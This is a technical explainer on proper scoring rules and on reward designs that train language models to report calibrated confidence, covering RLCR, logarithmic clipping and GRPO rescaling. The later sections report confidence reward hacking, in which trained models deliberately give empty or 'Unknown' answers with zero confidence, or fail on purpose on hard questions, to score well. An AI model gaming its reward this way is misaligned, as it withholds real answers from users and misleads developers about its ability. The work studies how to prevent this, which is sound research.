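The convex curve shows which rules are proper, but not how it relates to the way people use forecasts. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) made that connection by treating a score as a summary of many yes-or-no decisions.

Levinstein uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to explain why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. Alice loses 1 if she carries one in the rain, 2 if she carries one on a dry day, 4 if she goes without one in the rain, and nothing if she goes without one on a dry day. Compared with the better choice for the weather, she loses an extra 2 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and an extra 3 by going without one in the rain, so she should carry one when the chance of rain is above 2/5. A score that penalizes Alice by these extra losses is proper, because acting on her honest probability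 always minimizes her expected loss. It isn't strictly proper, because 0.41 and 0.99 lead her to the same choice and therefore get the same score.

Suppose now that we don't know who will use the forecast. A reader with threshold $t$ acts if the report is above $t$. After rescaling, acting needlessly costs this reader $t$ and failing to act costs $1-t$. If we average these costs over all readers, giving weight $m(t)$ to threshold $t$, the agent's reward is

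$$S(q,1) = -\int_q^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt, \qquad S(q,0) = -\int_0^q t\,m(t)\,dt.$$

A constant weight of 2 gives integrals of $-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which are the Brier score. A weight of $1/(t(1-t))$ gives $\log q$ and $\log(1-q)$, the logarithmic score. These weights are the factors multiplying $p-q$ in the two derivatives above. They also measure how sharply the honest curve bends, since $m(t)=G''(t)$.

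We can now see exactly who loses when an agent that believes 0.7 reports 0.9. Readers with thresholds below 0.7 would have acted anyway, and those with thresholds above 0.9 still don't. Only the readers in between change their minds, and all of them change for the worse. A reader with a threshold of 0.8 expects a cost of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from acting and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from not acting, so the false report costs this reader 0.10. In general the cost is $t-0.7$, and adding it up with the Brier weight gives

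$$\int_{0.7}^{0.9} 2(t-0.7)\,dt = 0.04,$$

the squared distortion again.

If no readers had thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, the agent could move its report between those values without lowering its expected reward. To make the agent report its exact belief, a rule must therefore give some weight to every interval of thresholds, however narrow. Such a rule is strictly proper. A single threshold leaves a wide gap on either side, and two thresholds, say 9% for the people deciding whether to shelter from a tornado and 40% for the farmer with the herd, still leave three intervals within which the agent can move its report without a loss.

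Under some technical conditions, a scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when it is a weighted average of decision costs. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on methods for combining probabilities, checked the logarithmic case in a simulated betting game. Each method's shortfall from an ideal bettor matched the weighted average to four decimal places.

According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), AI developers commonly train models with proper scoring rules such as the logarithmic score, but often choose the final model using a measure with one fixed threshold. Such a measure doesn't show how well a model would serve someone who uses a different threshold.

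### How proper rules differ

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, the true probability, so an agent that knows this probability and can report it does best by being honest under any of them. The rules differ in how much they penalize other reports. The table shows the reward when an agent reports a high probability for an event that then doesn't happen. It includes a third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$. We subtract 1 from this score so that a perfect forecast earns 0, as it does under the other two rules.

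| Report | Brier score | Spherical score minus 1 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.45 | −0.92 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.89 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −6.91 |

Under the Brier and spherical scores, the penalty for a confident error never exceeds 1. Under the logarithmic score, each extra nine in the stated confidence, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, adds about 2.3 to the penalty, without limit. This unlimited penalty causes a problem when the agent also chooses the answer it is rating.

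Which treatment is better depends on the decisions at stake. In Levinstein's example, whether his house has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of burning down within a year makes a large difference to what he should pay for insurance. Yet an agent that believes 1% and reports 0.01% loses only 0.0001 under the Brier score, against 0.036 under the logarithmic score. At still smaller probabilities, the logarithmic score penalizes such errors too heavily, because chances of one in a million and one in ten million would lead him to the same decision. For rain, he prefers the spherical score, which has most of its weight near one half, where decisions about picnics and baseball tickets tend to change.

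Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose an event happens 5% of the time, and one forecaster always reports 0.1% while another always reports 12%. Under the Brier score, the average penalty for the error is 0.0024 for the first and 0.0049 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are 0.148 and 0.029, so the second ranks well ahead. The difference matters in practice because Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic one.

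The Brier score is also symmetric in belief and report. An agent that believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses as much expected score as one that believes 0.9 and reports 0.7. Under the logarithmic score, the first loses 0.15 and the second 0.12. Savage showed that a scoring rule for yes-or-no events has this symmetry only if the expected loss is proportional to the squared distance between belief and report.

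### The incentive to find out more

An agent can be honest and still know very little, like a forecaster who always reports the long-run frequency of rain. Whether a scoring rule also makes it worthwhile to learn more is a separate question, and *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) compares the common rules on it.

In the model, an agent must predict tomorrow's toss of a coin that may be biased. At first, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The agent can toss the coin today as often as it likes, at a cost of $c$ per toss. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, it believes that the next toss will land heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The model could also describe a company that wants to know which of two advertisements users will click and can pay people to try them first.

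More tosses never lower the agent's expected reward, leaving their cost aside, because $G$ is convex. Fresh evidence moves the belief up or down, and the average height of a convex curve at the two new beliefs is at least its height at the old one. The more sharply the curve bends, the more an extra toss is worth. After $n$ tosses of a coin with bias $p$, the next one adds roughly $p(1-p)G''(p)/(2n^2)$, so the agent stops after about

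$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,G''(p)}{2c}}$$

tosses.

Doubling all rewards would increase an agent's effort, so a fair comparison of scoring rules needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues adjust each rule so that a report of one half earns 0 and an agent that knows the coin's bias exactly earns 1 on average. If each toss deducts 0.0001 from the agent's reward, their approximation gives about 160 tosses under the logarithmic score, whatever the bias. Under the Brier score, it gives about 170 tosses for a fair coin but only 75 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. The Brier score thus gives an agent less reason to study events that are already close to certain.

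They then derive an index proportional to the agent's average error when tosses are cheap. The index is 0.260 for the logarithmic score, 0.279 for the Brier score, 0.296 for the spherical score and 0.253 for the best possible rule. The agent's average error is thus about 7% larger under the Brier score than under the logarithmic score, which is within 3% of the best.

These differences are small and depend on how one measures error. If large errors matter far more than small ones (if one averages the eighth or a higher power of the error), the Brier score does better than the logarithmic score. Under any of these rules, the cost of a toss must fall by a factor of 16 to halve the error. The results are exact only as the cost approaches zero, although simulations with higher costs gave similar results. For someone choosing a reward, its size relative to the cost of effort probably matters more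 than the choice between these two rules.

### Calibration and informativeness

The Brier score rewards two different achievements, and a simple formula separates them. Let $r$ be the frequency with which the event happens when the agent makes a given report $q$. The expected reward above, with $r$ in place of the belief, is $-r(1-r)-(q-r)^2$. Averaging this over all reports gives a result that *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) states for the Brier score as a penalty. As a reward, it is

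$$\text{average reward} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q-r)^2\big] + \text{Var}(r) - \text{Var}(Y).$$

The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero if events happen as often as the agent predicts. The second measures informativeness, which is how well the agent's reports separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it isn't. The third depends only on how variable the outcomes are.

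Finley's tornado forecasts illustrate these terms. The first row of the table treats his forecasts as certain, with a warning counted as a report of 1 and no warning as a report of 0. The second row uses how often tornadoes followed each kind of forecast, and the last row uses the overall tornado frequency for every occasion.

| Reports | Calibration loss | Informativeness | Variance of outcomes | Brier reward |
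|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with a warning, 0 without | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.018 | −0.034 |
| 0.28 with a warning, 0.009 without | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.018 | −0.015 |
| 0.018 every time | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.018 |

Finley's forecasts score much worse than the constant forecast when read as certainties, entirely because of overconfidence. The warnings are equally informative in the first two rows, and relabeling them alone moves the reward from worst to best. To score above −0.015, Finley would have needed to learn something new about tornadoes. His warnings explained about 14% of the variance in outcomes. In the second row, the average report is about 16% when a tornado struck and 1.6% when none did. *One Curve, Different Weights* proves that, for calibrated forecasts, the gap between these two averages always equals the share of variance explained.

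An agent can thus raise its Brier reward by correcting its probabilities or by learning to tell cases apart. A reward for calibration alone would remove the incentive to tell cases apart. Other proper scores split in the same way, but each uses its own convex function instead of squares.

The Brier score can also be broken down by decision threshold to show where the losses arise. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a Brier curve, which plots the loss at each threshold. The area under it equals the Brier penalty. A second curve shows what the loss would be if the model were perfectly calibrated, and the area between the two curves is the calibration loss. A hospital that treats patients above a 10% risk can check whether the model's calibration errors fall near 10% or where they don't affect treatment decisions.

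### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the agent maximizes its expected score, but a risk-averse agent may give up some expected score for a more predictable one. With a report of 0.7, the rain forecaster gets −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it doesn't, whereas a report of 0.5 guarantees −0.25. A risk-averse forecaster may therefore report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one it believes.

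Training only approximates this maximum. Gneiting and Raftery note that fitting a model by optimizing its average score under a strictly proper rule should lead to the true probabilities as the data grow, if the model can express them. With the logarithmic score, this method is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model. With limited data, different proper rules can lead to different models.

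The agent must also have no other stake in its report. Suppose customers prefer confident forecasts, and the agent gains an extra $b$ times whatever probability it reports. Under the Brier score, the derivative becomes $2(p-q)+b$, and the best report is $p+b/2$. With $b=0.1$, an agent that believes 0.7 should report 0.75. Under the logarithmic score, it should report about 0.72. Even a tiny extra reward shifts the report, because a small distortion barely lowers the expected score. Reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70 lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.0001. Multiplying the Brier score by ten would cut the shift from 0.05 to 0.005, but wouldn't remove it.

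The agent must also have no influence on the outcome, an assumption that Levinstein makes explicit for his bets. He notes that the chance of a promotion is different from the chance of a promotion if you bribe your boss.

Finally, the agent must expect a score for every forecast, whatever happens. If forecasts are scored only when it rains, dry days don't affect the expected score, and the best report is 1. Suppose instead that the agent receives a score on every rainy day but on only half of the dry ones, and an unscored day counts as 0. An agent that believes the chance of rain is 0.7 then expects 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%, of its scores to come from rainy days, so under either rule it should report 0.82.

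## What if the agent chooses the answer as well as the confidence?

A language model that gives an answer and states a confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is right, so it partly chooses the event that determines its score. A weather forecaster, by contrast, reports on an event that somebody else has picked. Suppose someone asks who designed a little-known bridge, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. The model can give that guess with a confidence of 0.3, or it can answer "a teapot", which has no chance of being right, with a confidence of 0.

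Under the Brier score, the teapot earns more than the best guess because it is certain to be wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the agent reports that probability honestly, the average reward is $-p(1-p)$. This is −0.21 for the best guess and 0 for the teapot. Even an answer that is 95% likely to be right earns about −0.05, and an agent can find an answer it is sure is wrong much more easily than one it is sure is right. Properness guarantees that honest confidence is the best report for a given answer, but not that a better answer earns more.

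Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which brought both its Brier penalty and its ECE to a perfect 0. In another run, they let the reward change only the part of the response in which the model analyzes and states its confidence. The model could then no longer choose the event it was scored on, so accuracy held at 62.0%, and ECE fell to 0.08.

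### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is to add the Brier score to the binary correctness reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states a confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected reward of

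$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The squared gap on the right is the usual penalty for misreporting confidence, so the best confidence is $q=p$. An honest model then earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. These two results make up the theorem of Damani and colleagues. For the bridge, the best guess now earns 0.09 on average and the teapot still earns 0.

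RLCR weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. When a model has almost no chance of being right, an honest attempt earns barely more than giving up. Under the binary correctness reward, five extra percentage points of accuracy add 0.05 to the expected reward, whatever the starting accuracy. Under RLCR, they add 0.0925 if accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but only 0.0075 if it rises from 5% to 10%.

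That small advantage disappears if the confidence term has a larger weight. With a weight of $k$ on the Brier score, the honest expected reward is

$$p-k\,p(1-p) = kp^2-(k-1)p.$$

Doubling the weight makes the expected reward for an honest attempt $2p^2-p$. At $p=0.3$ this is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so deliberate failure is again the better choice. The same is true whenever $p$ is below one half. In general, deliberate failure earns more than an honest attempt on some range of hard questions if and only if the weight $k$ is above 1.

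A model could also fail on purpose only some of the time, for example by making a real attempt in half of its responses. On any given question, this never earns a higher expected reward than the better of full effort and no effort. Under every proper rule, the expected reward for honest reporting is a convex function of the probability of being correct, so its maximum between 0 and the model's actual ability is at one of the two ends.

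Under the double weight, a model should try to answer the questions it has a better than even chance of getting right and deliberately fail the rest. Tan, Lin and colleagues warn in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that developers may not notice this if overall accuracy rises during training.

Some developers may want a model to give up when its chance of success is low. A weight of $k$ sets the threshold for giving up at $(k-1)/k$, so with a weight of 1.25, failing is the better choice when the chance of success is below 20%.

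### The logarithmic score and clipping

The logarithmic score has the same fault at every weight. With 1 point added for a right answer, the honest expected reward is $p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is −0.31 at $p=0.3$, and giving up pays whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Raising the bonus for a right answer to $\lambda$ changes the slope of the honest curve to

$$\lambda+\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$. A bonus of 5 brings this point down to about 0.7%. No finite bonus brings it to zero.

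Damani and colleagues show that, in general, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the most by which a wrong answer can outscore a right one at the same stated confidence $q$. Under the Brier score this gap is $(1-q)^2-q^2=1-2q$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The same bonus works for the spherical score. Under the logarithmic score the gap is $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, and no fixed bonus is enough because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0.

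Clipping limits the gap by keeping the stated confidence away from 0 and 1. If the lowest possible report is 1/203, the gap can't exceed $\log 202$, or about 5.3. A bonus of 5.3 then removes the incentive to fail. Dividing the logarithmic score by 5.3 and using a bonus of 1 has the same effect. Tan and colleagues relate this to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" that Shuford, Albert and Massengill described in 1966. However, a model can no longer report a chance of 1 in 1,000 differently from a chance of 1 in 203.

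Damani and colleagues tested the unclipped logarithmic version on a toy task. The model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and must predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. After training with RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. After training with the logarithmic version, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right. This is because, under the formula, an attempt has a higher expected reward than the invalid answer only if it is more than 65% likely to be correct. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, even five identical draws make a sixth only 60% likely.

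On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of hacking. That test may have been too easy to reveal selective failure, because its questions came with both key paragraphs. During training, they had removed one or both from two thirds of the questions.

### How well RLCR worked

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 of these HotpotQA questions. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it and states its confidence. They compared RLCR with training on the binary correctness reward alone, and with that same training plus a separate model that learns to predict whether each answer is right.

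The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The last column in each half is AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
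| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. It reduced the Brier penalty from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly by correcting the general overconfidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.621 would have had a penalty of about 0.235. The remaining 0.025 of the improvement came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which explained about a tenth of the variance in correctness.

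The separate confidence model came close on HotpotQA but ranked answers less well elsewhere, and it requires running two large models. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. They also found that a model trained with RLCR, asked the same question repeatedly, can give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Results varied around the averages. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it reported 85% to 100% confidence on every question.

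Results on mathematics were less clear-cut. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR was about as accurate as the binary correctness reward (72.7% against 72.9%) and better calibrated (an ECE of 0.10 against 0.26). But the separate confidence model had the same ECE as RLCR and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched that ranking only when the model was first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This version answered only 43.8% of questions on other subjects correctly. It often found the right answer in its reasoning but gave a random number as its final answer. Adding one line to the instructions raised accuracy to 49.8%, so this was probably a habit learned from mathematics rather than a way to make a low stated confidence accurate.

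The reward accounts for more of the improvement in calibration than the extra reasoning does. Damani and colleagues separated the two by adding the uncertainty analysis to the model trained for correctness and removing it from the RLCR model. On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote less than half as much.

They also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.31, as expected from a reward with a single threshold.

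RLCR also improved the calibration of two other models, though not equally. On HotpotQA, it lowered the ECE of OLMo-2-7B from 0.38 to 0.09, but the ECE of the newer Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for both models.

### When is a pair of rewards safe?

Tan and colleagues start from any pair of smooth formulas, $f(q)$ for a right answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. They prove that a model never gains by misreporting its confidence or by giving a worse answer exactly when

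$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1}=\frac{g'(q)}{q}\le 0 \ \text{ for every } q, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0),$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as the confidence approaches 0. The condition on the derivatives makes the pair proper. The common ratio is minus the weight that the rule gives to readers who act at threshold $q$. If the ratio is negative everywhere, honesty and best effort are both strictly optimal.

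The inequality at 0 ensures that the model can't gain by swapping a right answer for a wrong one. Under a proper rule, $f$ never falls as the stated confidence rises, and $g$ never rises. So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidence 0, it does so whatever confidence the model states with either. The slope of the honest curve, $f(p)-g(p)$, is therefore never negative, so a better chance of being right can't lower the expected reward.

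Any pair that passes this test can be rewritten as a bonus plus a proper score, so it also meets the condition of Damani and colleagues. The new form is easier to check because checking it requires only the two rewards for a confidence of 0.

Tan and colleagues then show how to build such pairs from tests that penalize errors by $t/(1-t)$, the rule that makes a model answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. Imagine that the model takes many of these tests at once, each with a different $t$ and a weight $w(t)$. It states a single confidence $q$, answers on every test with $t$ below $q$, and abstains on the rest. Its total reward is

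$$f(q)=\int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q)=-\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Differentiating gives $f'(q)=w(q)$ and $g'(q)=-w(q)\,q/(1-q)$. Both ratios in the condition are then $-w(q)/(1-q)$, which is never positive. Both integrals are 0 at $q=0$, so the pair passes. This makes sense because a model that fails deliberately and reports 0 abstains on every test and earns nothing, while an honest model answers only on tests where it expects to gain. Conversely, every safe pair is an average of this kind plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong ones, with the first constant at least as large as the second.

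RLCR corresponds to the weights $w(t)=2(1-t)$, so the tests with the harshest penalties count least. Equal weights give $f(q)=q$ and $g(q)=q+\log(1-q)$, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also averages uniformly over thresholds but gets exactly the RLCR reward. The two averages differ because they scale the reward on each test differently. Multiplying each test's reward by $2(1-t)$ turns the hybrid into RLCR.

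The hybrid is safe even though it penalizes confident errors without limit, as the logarithmic score does, because only the penalty for a right answer given with low confidence has to be bounded. The table compares the rewards so far. Under each one, an agent that deliberately fails and reports a confidence of 0 earns 0.

| Reward | Right answer, confidence 0 | Honest attempt at $p=0.3$ | Failure pays when $p$ is below |
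|---|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 1 | 0.30 | never |
| Brier score alone | −1 | −0.21 | 1 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | never |
| Correctness + twice Brier | −1 | −0.12 | 0.5 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | −∞ | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0 | 0.05 | never |

### Do models learn to fail?

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with these rewards and found confidence reward hacking on some datasets. Most of their results come from Qwen 2.5 (3B), which has about 3 billion parameters. The table shows its percentage accuracy on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and on HotpotQA-Modified, in which each question is missing two randomly chosen source passages.

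| Reward | DeepMath: easy | medium | hard | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 53.1 | 39.4 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 51.1 | 38.0 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + twice Brier | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + logarithmic ÷ 5.3, clipped | 53.3 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
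| Brier-log hybrid | 33.1 | 22.6 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, harder questions lost a larger share of their correct answers, as the theory predicts. Doubling the Brier weight cut correct answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The logarithmic version cut more at every level, which fits its higher break-even point. By the end of training, a model with a hackable reward might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

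The collapse on DeepMath goes further than the theory requires. With a double Brier weight, a model should still attempt problems it can solve more than half the time. There were presumably some of these, since the model trained for correctness solved 53% of the easy problems. The model may have learned to give up on hard problems and then begun giving up on easy ones too, much as Che and colleagues describe for abstention. Tan and colleagues don't test this, and they leave when hacking occurs to future work.

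On two other datasets, a hackable reward did little harm. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy on hard problems was 31.9% with the double Brier weight and 32.3% with a reward for correctness alone. On the original HotpotQA, the figures were 65.1% and 65.7%. An average of 32% could come from a model that nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails the others, rather than one with a 32% chance on each. Giving up on the problems it nearly always fails would then barely lower its accuracy. A developer who tested the double weight only on these two datasets could easily have concluded that it was safe.

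When the Brier score or the logarithmic score was the entire reward, accuracy was practically zero on all four datasets. With RLCR, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of accuracy with the binary correctness reward at every difficulty level. This independently supports the claim that RLCR preserves accuracy, since Tan and colleagues used different models from Damani and colleagues.

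The hybrid's results on DeepMath are harder to explain, because it lost between 13 and 20 percentage points despite being provably safe. The weak incentive on hard questions may be part of the reason. When the chance of success is 10%, an extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.01 to the expected reward under binary correctness, about 0.002 under RLCR and 0.001 under the hybrid. A safe reward guarantees that better answers get a higher expected reward, but the difference may be too small for training to find them.

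### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Safe rewards also differ in which mistakes about confidence they penalize most. RLCR penalizes overstating and understating the true probability equally if the errors are the same size. Under the hybrid, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.13 by claiming 90% and 0.05 by claiming 50%. The hybrid gives more weight to readers with high thresholds, who are the ones an overstatement misleads, so a model whose estimate of its own probability is uncertain does better to err on the low side.

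Tan and colleagues construct a family of rewards that runs from binary correctness, where confidence doesn't affect the reward, through RLCR to the hybrid. An adjustable constant sets how far each reward leans. In theory, the lean of a strictly proper reward shouldn't affect a model that finds the best report. But training is imperfect, and the trained models mostly reflected the lean. Models trained with rewards near the correctness end were overconfident, and overconfidence declined towards the hybrid end. On BigMath, both RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The exception was Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath, which often failed to give its answer in the required format.

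A developer can use this to correct a known bias, for example by choosing a reward that encourages underconfidence for a model that tends to be overconfident. The drop in accuracy on DeepMath is a reason not to make the correction too strong.

### Rival rewards

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use tools, objects to the narrow margin between right and wrong answers in RLCR. At a confidence of 0, a right answer earns the same as a wrong one, which might make learning sensitive to the mix of training questions. One of its remedies reduces the Brier weight to one third. An honest attempt at $p=0.3$ then earns 0.23 on average instead of 0.09, and a right answer earns at least two thirds of a point more than a wrong one. But the incentive to report the right confidence is also only a third as strong.

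Its other remedy uses separate confidence terms for right and wrong answers, each with its own multiplier, so that a strict margin always separates the two. Such a design needs care. If the terms are squared errors with multipliers $\beta_1$ for right answers and $\beta_2$ for wrong ones, the best report is

$$q=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)},$$

which equals $p$ only when the multipliers are the same. If $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, a model with a 70% chance of being right should claim 82%. The margin would protect the answer, but the reward would no longer be proper.

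Newer methods still build on the simple sum. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps correctness minus the squared error as its scoring rule and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

### What remains untested

Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues experimented only on models with at most about 8 billion parameters. A larger, more capable model has fewer questions on which failing would earn more reward, but it may also be better at recognizing them. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models are more likely to fail deliberately when calibration is the only reward.

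The theory also assumes that the grader is always correct. If a grader rejects 5% of right answers at random, the best confidence to report for an answer that is certainly right is 0.95. If it accepts some wrong answers, the model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to pass, which may not be the one most likely to be true. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because mistakes by the automatic checker could make training unstable.

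Both sets of results concern a single answer that is entirely right or entirely wrong, so they don't cover partial credit. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* builds on RLCR for models that reason about several possible answers. It is also not always clear what counts as failure. When a question is missing the passages needed to answer it, "not enough information" may be the most useful reply, but a grader with a fixed list of answers marks it wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should give that reply with full confidence or guess with confidence near 0.

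## Can training algorithms and contests undo a proper rule?

An agent rarely receives a proper score unchanged, because training software rescales scores before it adjusts the model, and contests turn them into ranks and prizes. Honest reporting stays optimal if every score is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the amount added or subtracted is one the agent's report can't affect, such as its rivals' average score. But a multiplier that depends on the outcome changes the best report, as it did for the forecaster who went unscored on half of the dry days. A prize for the top score also changes the best report, because an agent that loses narrowly gets no more than one that loses badly.

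### How GRPO rescales a reward

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a common algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each response with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

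$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ then become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that subtracting the group's average reward does not harm a proper rule. With $G$ responses in a group, it shrinks the expected advantage of every report by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards does harm the rule, because the spread depends on the outcome.

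Two responses are enough to show the problem. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7, and the model reports 0.7 in one response and 0.9 in the other. The table shows what happens to the 0.9 report under the Brier score.

| Report of 0.9 | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| After subtracting the group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
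| After also dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Before the division, reporting 0.9 gains a little on wet days and loses four times as much on dry days, so on average training favors the honest report. The division makes the gain and the loss equal. Since it rains more often than not, training then favors reporting 0.9.

The same thing happens in larger groups once the reports have gathered around some value $q$. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, a small increase in the report raises the score in proportion to $1-q$ if the event happens and lowers it in proportion to $q$ if it doesn't. The spread of the group's scores has the same proportions in the two cases, so dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The average push on the report is then proportional to $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, the slope of the linear score, which rewards exaggeration all the way to 0 or 1.

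Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern by simulating the advantages for a true probability of 0.7. When the reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the division made little difference. As the reports concentrated around 0.7, GRPO began to give higher reports too large an advantage, and the error grew as the model became more confident. The rewards then varied more when the event did not happen, so the division shrank the penalty for overconfidence the most.

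### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own randomly chosen probability of a yes. A very simple model reported a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and received the logarithmic score as its reward. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on real laboratory experiments in which biologists had turned down a gene in human cells. The model had to estimate the probability that this strongly affected a given pattern of gene activity.

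They compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, and with two other algorithms that don't either, RLOO and PPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses, and PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. Accuracy in the table is the share of reports that fall on the correct side of one half.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without the division | RLOO | PPO |
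|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, artificial data | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| ECE, gene data | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| AUROC, artificial data | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, gene data | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, artificial data | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, gene data | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. This explains its ECE, because if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the more likely answer is right about 75% of the time, 24 percentage points below the stated 99%. Checking only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

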